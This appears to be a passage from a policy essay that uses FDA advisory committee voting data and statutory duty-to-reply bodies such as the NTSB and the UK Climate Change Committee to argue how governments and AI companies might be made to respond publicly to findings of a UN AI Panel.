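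### What drug advisory committees show

Nonbinding advice can be very influential if someone with power has asked for it. For example, the FDA decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States. Before a difficult decision, it can ask a committee of outside experts to study the evidence and vote, usually in public. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with what the FDA later did, and the two matched in 262 cases, or 88%. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* gives a similar figure of 85% for 88 meetings. For new drugs, Daval and colleagues found these results by November 2022:

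| Committee's vote | FDA approved the drug | FDA had not approved it | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 142 | 5 | 97% |
| Against approval | 20 | 40 | 67% |

The FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had voted against, but many of these approvals came years later, when there may have been new evidence. One year after the vote, the FDA had followed 88% of the negative votes and 85% of the positive ones. However, it rarely asked the committee again before approving a drug that the committee had voted against.

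The overall figure of 88% may also overstate the committees' influence. Both the committees and the FDA favoured most new drugs, so by a simple calculation they would have agreed about 62% of the time even if their decisions had been unrelated. Some of the remaining agreement probably arose because both looked at the same data. Daval and colleagues add that the advisers may have predicted the FDA's decision, or the FDA may have organised meetings to favour the result it wanted.

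The FDA also decides when to consult its advisers. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including cost and the pandemic. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it, and the public controversy damaged the agency's reputation. An agency can avoid this kind of embarrassment by consulting its advisers less often.

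The study is good evidence that a regulator can work closely for years with advisers who have no power to decide. It gives little reason to think the UN Panel would have more influence if its members started voting on AI models. A drug company has to submit its trial data to the FDA and can't sell its product until the FDA agrees, and the advisers answer a specific question about a specific drug. The Panel has no regulator waiting for its answer, no right to the data, and a much broader subject.

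### A duty to reply

There is an option between advice that governments can ignore and findings that bind them, which is to make them answer in public. Several advisory bodies already have this right:

| Who gives the advice | Who has to reply | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board | The Secretary of Transportation | A written answer to each recommendation within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal |
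| UK Climate Change Committee | The UK government | A response to the committee's annual progress report by 15 October |
| EFSA, on genetically modified food | The European Commission | An explanation if its draft decision differs from EFSA's opinion |

The US National Transportation Safety Board is probably the best model for AI. It investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, and it can demand records and question witnesses, but it can't make safety rules or punish anyone. Investigators therefore get the evidence they need, while officials remain responsible for deciding what to do.

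A long disagreement about babies on planes shows how a reply can help. The board wants children under two to have their own safety seats rather than sit on a parent's lap. In 2005, the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, decided not to require this. It argued that some families would drive if they had to buy another ticket, and that driving is more dangerous than flying. Both sides accept that a safety seat protects a baby better in a crash, but they disagree about a rule's overall effect. Because the agency gave its reasons, outsiders can check its estimate about driving.

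A reply doesn't guarantee action, however. British governments set the country's first six carbon budgets (five-year limits on emissions) at the levels the Climate Change Committee recommended, but the committee has repeatedly complained that their policies were not enough to meet those limits. Officials can also learn to write long replies that commit them to nothing.

The UN Panel makes findings rather than recommendations, so governments would have to say whether they accept a finding and what they are doing about it. For example, a government could respond to the finding that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" by accepting it and describing its plans, accepting it and explaining why it will do nothing, or rejecting it and giving its evidence. The public would learn more from any of these responses than from a statement that the government "notes" the report.

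The General Assembly could ask governments to reply to the Panel's findings but couldn't legally compel them to. A sensible request would cover about ten findings a year and go only to countries that host frontier developers, since few people would read answers from all 193 member states. The United States might refuse, and publicly listing the governments that didn't reply would put little pressure on one that already opposes the Panel. The EU's qualified alerts come closer to creating a binding duty.

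National laws could also require companies to reply. Until then, the UN Panel and the Safety Report could send each company the passages about it before publication and print its answer in an annex. The company could then correct mistakes before they reached governments. The experts would keep control of their text, and they could start with their next reports because they would need no new powers.

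If Guterres's framework leads to an authority that can inspect or block models, governments should keep that authority separate from the UN Panel. The authority could ask the Panel for scientific advice and explain publicly whenever it didn't follow that advice. Governments should set out in law when the authority has to ask, so that it can't avoid awkward advice by holding fewer meetings.
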